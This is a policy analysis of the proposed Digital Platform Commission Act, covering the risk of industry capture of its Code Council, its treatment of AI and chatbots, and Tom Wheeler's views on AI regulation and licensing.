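### Would the industry capture the council?

The regulatory capture that Michael Nelson feared seems most likely to happen in the Code Council, because the bill would give companies seats on the body that drafts their rules. They could influence the rules without winning many votes, because a platform's engineers know far more about its systems than a professor who attends once a month, and the Commission would start from the text they had helped to write. The largest companies might also favor codes that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. The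 bill reserves at least three of the six platform seats for the largest platforms or their trade associations, and would allow them to hold all six.

In the 2020 design, the main protection is the agency's power to rewrite or bypass the council's work. The council would also have to disclose the submissions it received, and the agency's staff would support it so that members would not have to rely on the companies for technical help. Industry members would owe the council "unbiased, faithful service", as industry representatives on American delegations to international conferences do, though this obligation seems hard to enforce.

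The bill relies more on seat limits and conflict-of-interest rules. Platforms get a third of the seats instead of half, and the other 12 members may not work for a company the Commission significantly regulates or hold a financial interest in one. The Commission can waive this rule for minor interests if it publishes a notice. But the rule does not apply to the platform members, so an employee of a social network could vote on a code for that network. The bill also requires no waiting period, so a technical expert could leave a platform one month, join the council the next, and later return to the platform.

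Wheeler and his co-authors cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, as a partial model. FINRA proposes rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides whether to approve them. FINRA's record offers some evidence on how well a regulator supervises an industry body. They acknowledged that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found in 2012 that the SEC's oversight of FINRA needed improvement. GAO reached a similar conclusion in 2021 after analyzing 69 SEC reviews of FINRA and judging them less rigorous than they should have been, according to InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra* (2021). GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024) reports that the SEC had carried out the 2021 recommendations by June 2022.

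These audits do not show that brokers wrote themselves easy rules. FINRA also has more power than the Code Council would, since it examines firms and enforces its rules against them. Still, the SEC took a decade to satisfy its auditors, even though it was an established regulator with a large staff. A new Commission would have to supervise its council while hiring staff and writing its first rules.

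Open Banking went wrong in a different way. The 2020 authors had interviewed Imran Gulamhuseinwala, the trustee who ran the British standards body, and an independent investigation of that body began a month after they published. According to the CMA's *Update on Open Banking*, the investigators found in 2021 that the trustee had too much power and too few checks, and that the body had failed to manage conflicts of interest. Gulamhuseinwala resigned, though the investigators found no evidence that anyone had exploited the conflicts for private gain.

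*Open Banking Lessons Learned Review* (Baker, 2022) examined the CMA's part in the failure. The CMA had expected the work to take about two years and the standards body to cost the industry no more than £20 million. After five years the work was unfinished and the body had cost more than £150 million. For most of the trustee's tenure the body's board had only two members, and neither the CMA nor the banks took clear responsibility for its management. The Code Council would be less exposed to these management problems because it would have 18 members, public meetings and a published record. The delays are more worrying for Wheeler's argument because the scheme had a narrow task and was backed by a regulator's order.

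Baker also found support for Wheeler's method. The CMA's order set out principles and left the technical details to the standards body. Baker considered this central to the project's technical success, since nobody could have specified the details in advance, but the flexibility also led to disputes over what the order covered. The resulting system handled 36 million payments in January 2026 and has more than 17.5 million "user connections", according to Open Banking Limited's *New analysis reveals £43bn annual open banking opportunity for the UK economy* (2026). The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* points out that one person can have several connections, so the number of people is smaller.

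Britain is now replacing its temporary open banking standards body with a permanent one. KPMG's *Open banking future entity industry evaluation recommendation report* describes how companies in the industry scored two rival proposals for the permanent body. In 2026 the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, was still waiting for the legal power to set open banking rules itself. The Commission would have rulemaking power from the start and could overrule a council that favored the platforms too much.

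## How the 2023 bill treats AI, and what Wheeler proposed for AI

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI systems "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license of a developer that broke its safety standards. Two days later Bennet and Welch reintroduced their bill, with new passages on AI. The hearing gave them good publicity, but they had almost certainly settled the text before it. Bennet had already introduced two smaller AI bills that spring, according to Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency*. One would have set up a task force to find gaps in the government's AI policies, and the other would have required federal agencies to name an official to oversee emerging technology.

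### What changed from 2022

The 2022 bill already dealt with the algorithms that rank posts and search results. It defined an algorithmic process, in the summary by the Office of Senator Michael Bennet, as computation that determines how a platform presents information to its users. That wording fits a news feed well, but it hardly fits a program that writes an essay or turns down a loan application. The 2023 text from the U.S. Senate made these changes:

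- An algorithmic process now includes computation that makes a decision or generates content.
- A digital platform now includes a service offering "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes".
- A new finding warns that generative AI threatens to magnify the harms the bill blames on platforms.
- The possible rules for systemically important platforms now include audits of their algorithms and "explainability", meaning that a company can give an understandable account of why its system produced a result.
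- The Code Council's work expressly includes transparency and accountability for algorithmic processes.
- The Commission must establish an age-appropriate design code and start work on age-verification standards.

The children's provisions are not specifically about AI. Axios compared the design code to those of Britain and California. The Commission would have a deadline to finish the code, but its deadline for the age-verification standards would only require it to start work on them.

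The amended bill requires the Commission only to decide whether to write rules on audits and public risk assessments, so a Commission that voted against all such rules would still comply. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), overstated this provision by describing the bill as requiring certain platforms to conduct the audits and assessments.

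### A chatbot under the bill

A company whose only product is a chatbot with a hundred million users is probably a digital platform under the bill, since the sponsors must have added the phrase about generated content with such services in mind. But the phrase fits poorly with the rest of the definition, which requires a platform to be an "intermediary". Each user talks only to the company's software, so the company isn't connecting users with anyone else.

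The stray "and" in the definition is also a bigger problem for a chatbot like this one than for a marketplace, because the chatbot never connects its users with one another. A court would probably read the word as "or", as Senator Bennet's office did again in its summary of the 2023 bill, because a literal reading would give the new phrase very little effect.

A large company could not exempt its chatbot from the bill by treating it as a sideline. The bill exempts a business whose online sales are a trivial part of what it does, but it counts a separable online service as its own platform. If a carmaker ran a public chatbot through a subsidiary, the Commission would have authority over the chatbot but not over the carmaker.

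Designation as systemically important is much less likely, because it requires "significant engagement among users". People who talk privately with the software are not engaging with each other, even if they have a hundred million conversations. The company could therefore stay outside the audit and explainability rules however large it grew. Group chats or a feed of shared conversations would strengthen the Commission's case for designation, so a cautious company has a reason to leave them out.

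By contrast, the Commission would almost certainly designate a social network with a built-in chatbot. The Commission's rules could then reach all the network's algorithmic processes, including the chatbot. Two nearly identical chatbots could face different rules because one shared an owner and an app with a social network, which seems hard to justify.

The Commission could regulate the stand-alone chatbot in other ways, such as writing general rules for all platforms or asking the Code Council for a code on chatbots. If those rules required audits, the company would argue that Congress meant to exempt it, because the bill lists audits only among the rules for systemically important platforms. The children's code is easier to defend, because the Commission chooses which companies must follow it and the bill does not limit that choice to systemically important ones. For a chatbot popular with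 teenagers, the strictest rules in the bill might well come from the children's code, and the AI amendments might add little.

The bill does not require a developer to obtain a license or to test a model before releasing it. The word "licensee" appears once, in a clause on who receives copies of the Commission's reports, and is apparently left over from the FCC's statute. The Commission could demand information from a platform about a model still in development, but it would have no express power to stop the release. It might try to require testing by rule, since one of its purposes is to make algorithmic processes safe. A developer would argue that Congress must grant such a large power clearly, and the Supreme Court has been receptive to that argument in recent years.

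### Whether Wheeler backed the 2023 version

Wheeler is not known to have formally endorsed the 2023 bill. Both sponsors quoted him in their 2022 press releases, but Nextgov's report on the 2023 release quoted only the two senators.

Wheeler publicly supported the bill. On the day it was introduced, Mitchell (2023) reported in *Wheeler presses for new oversight structure on AI* that Wheeler saw the growing need for AI rules as building momentum for a new agency. The following month, in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, Wheeler wrote that the bill's agency would have authority over digital technology, "including AI", and approved of its "agile risk-based approach".

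In October 2023, Wheeler appeared with both of the bill's sponsors at the launch of his book *Techlash*, which compares today's technology companies with the industrial giants of the late nineteenth century. According to the Brookings transcript, he said the country needed a structure flexible enough for "unknown unknowns like AI", and "thank goodness for these gentlemen for starting us down that path". This amounts to support for the bill's general design, but he said nothing about how its new definitions would work or whether they would cover chatbots.

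Wheeler also did not discuss the bill's limits when he raised open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify. He worried at the launch that AI had "escaped into the wild" in this way, and presented the proposed Commission as agile enough to deal with the effects. But the Commission would have jurisdiction only over digital platforms, which are online services, and someone who runs a downloaded model on a laptop is not using one. The Commission could perhaps regulate a website that distributed the model, or a social network where fake video made with it spread.

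### What he wanted for AI

Wheeler had made AI part of his case for an agency before the sponsors reintroduced their bill. In *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, published by Brookings in April 2023, he proposed that the agency judge whether companies were following its AI code and penalize those that were not.

Wheeler set out the plan more fully in June. He argued that some of the harm from AI is ordinary lawbreaking made easier. A scammer can now imitate a relative's voice from three seconds of audio, and an employer can discriminate with hiring software. He thought existing agencies needed only to enforce existing law in these cases. He said AI also worsens abuses that Congress had failed to stop on digital platforms, such as the collection of personal data and the spread of misinformation, and will cause new kinds of harm that nobody can list in advance.

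The bill is best suited to the platform abuses because its sponsors designed it to address them, as Bennet openly acknowledged at the book launch. Schumer, then Senate majority leader, was holding forums on AI legislation, and Bennet said he hoped Schumer would hear that "this can't just be about AI". Bennet said he found it hard to separate AI from platforms because AI already ran the recommendation systems that sent teenage girls to content damaging to their body image.

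Wheeler's proposals for AI began with extending the duty of care to developers. He wanted academics, government and civil society to have access to models. He also wanted companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI and where its training data came from, and he wanted labels on AI-made audio and video. His baseline for safety was the voluntary framework for managing AI risk published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body.

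The Commission could adopt by rule much of what Wheeler proposed for AI, but the bill requires none of it. Wheeler called the duty of care "an enforceable expectation", but the bill mentions it only in the nonbinding sense of Congress. The bill would also give researchers less than he proposed, because its pilot program offers them only data the Commission has collected, not access to the models.

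Wheeler's proposal also differs from the bill on which AI should face the strictest rules. He favored the European Union's approach, which bases the rules on what a system does, so a spam filter faces lighter rules than software that could endanger someone's life. The bill directs the Commission to tailor its rules to a platform's "size, dominance, and other attributes". A small start-up whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would face strict rules from the beginning under Wheeler's approach, but might be exempt under the bill as a small business.

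Wheeler's procedure for AI codes resembles the bill's, with a few additions. The agency would open each case with a detailed report on the problem and possible remedies, which he called a "prosecutor's brief" and which the bill does not require. He would also include government representatives, some from the agency itself, in the group that drafts the code, while the bill's Code Council has no seats for them. An advisory group would track the results continuously, whereas the bill's only fixed requirement for follow-up is a review every five years.

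### The argument over licensing

The bill does not create a license for AI, which Altman would have found a serious gap, but Wheeler doubted licensing from the start. He explained his doubts most fully in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (February 2024), which does not name the bill. As FCC chairman, he had run a system of more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcasters were supposed to provide a diversity of voices in return for their licenses, but over the years the industry got such obligations weakened or removed, and the licenses ended up protecting the companies that held them. He expected a license for advanced AI to do the same, keeping out new competitors and giving the largest developers a regulator to lobby.

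He also thought open-source models would make a license easy to evade, and he compared this to pirate radio. The FCC had once shut down a station made up of a laptop and a transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic, and he thought a "pirate AI" would be about as easy to set up.

Wheeler thought the FCC's approval of electronic devices was a better model. The toy Tickle Me Elmo, for example, had to meet a limit on its radio signals, but the agency did not tell the manufacturer how to build the toy. Wheeler wanted similar standards for the effects of AI that would apply to every provider. He called Altman's proposal for standards, an agency and a license "two-thirds of the right idea".

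The argument about competition is persuasive, particularly from someone who ran a licensing system. The argument about pirates is weaker, because a person willing to run an unlicensed model would ignore a behavioral code too. If only the largest models could do the worst damage, licensing those might still be worthwhile. Licensing also lets the government refuse a model before anyone is hurt, which a rule about effects usually does not.

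Wheeler's partial answer was that the government could require developers of the most powerful models to use red teams, people who attack a system to find its dangers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had done so without requiring a license. But later presidents can revoke executive orders, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025. Bennet had said at the book launch that nobody could regulate AI one administration at a time. The bill would not have preserved the order's testing requirement, because it did not include such a requirement.

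### The bill after 2023, and the AI bills of 2026

The sponsors tried to make their proposed agency part of Schumer's work on AI. On 19 September 2023, after the first forum, Bennet (2023) cited the bill in a letter to Schumer and wrote that "this moment requires a new federal agency". The joint letter with Graham and Warren followed on 23 January 2024. The Hill reported that the four senators said "piecemeal efforts to regulate technology have failed". In the copy published by Warren's office, they warned that AI could worsen existing harms to children and competition.

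Graham and Warren introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act in July 2023. According to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet, it too would have created a commission for online platforms, with national security among its aims. Unlike the Bennet–Welch bill, it had a Republican sponsor and would have required the largest platforms to hold a license. Neither bill reached the Senate floor.

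LegiScan's *US SB1671* lists the Bennet–Welch bill as pending in the Commerce Committee, but the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The sponsors do not appear to have reintroduced it in 2025 or 2026, though Senator Bennet's office still features it on its technology page.

Wheeler has since turned his attention to who controls AI. At a panel in December 2025, he warned that three companies controlled two-thirds of the computing power used for AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures, and warned that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they already know. He cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as an example of a better approach because it required the FCC to find and open the chokepoints that established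 companies controlled. In the Brookings version, he noted that this took the FCC more than 100 rulemakings and other actions, so he still saw an expert agency as essential.

That spring he and Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, criticized the Trump administration's AI plan in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework*. "Power does not regulate itself," they wrote. In May, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argued in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that whoever controls the infrastructure will decide whether entrepreneurs or a few large firms build AI applications. This is the reasoning behind the old duty to deal, applied to models and computing power. No comment by Wheeler on the Digital Platform Commission Act from either year has been found.

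By then Congress was working on a different kind of AI regulator. The AI policy publication Transformer compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department for the most advanced AI, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by early December.

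These proposals address the chatbot problem because they regulate advanced models whether or not users talk to one another. But they could miss a ranking algorithm that harms teenagers, which the Digital Platform Commission Act would cover, because the algorithm may be far too simple to count as advanced AI. The Commerce Department is also formally less independent than a five-member commission, though the difference has shrunk now that the president can dismiss commissioners at will.

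Wheeler has made no known statement on the three proposals, and his latest known article on AI policy dates from May 2026. His earlier arguments suggest he would have mixed views of them. Approval before release works much like the license he opposed, and he wanted rules for every provider of AI, including those far from the frontier. At the 2023 book launch he also resisted leaving AI to NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. But his complaint was that NIST could not enforce its own advice, and that complaint would not apply to a regulator that could block a model.
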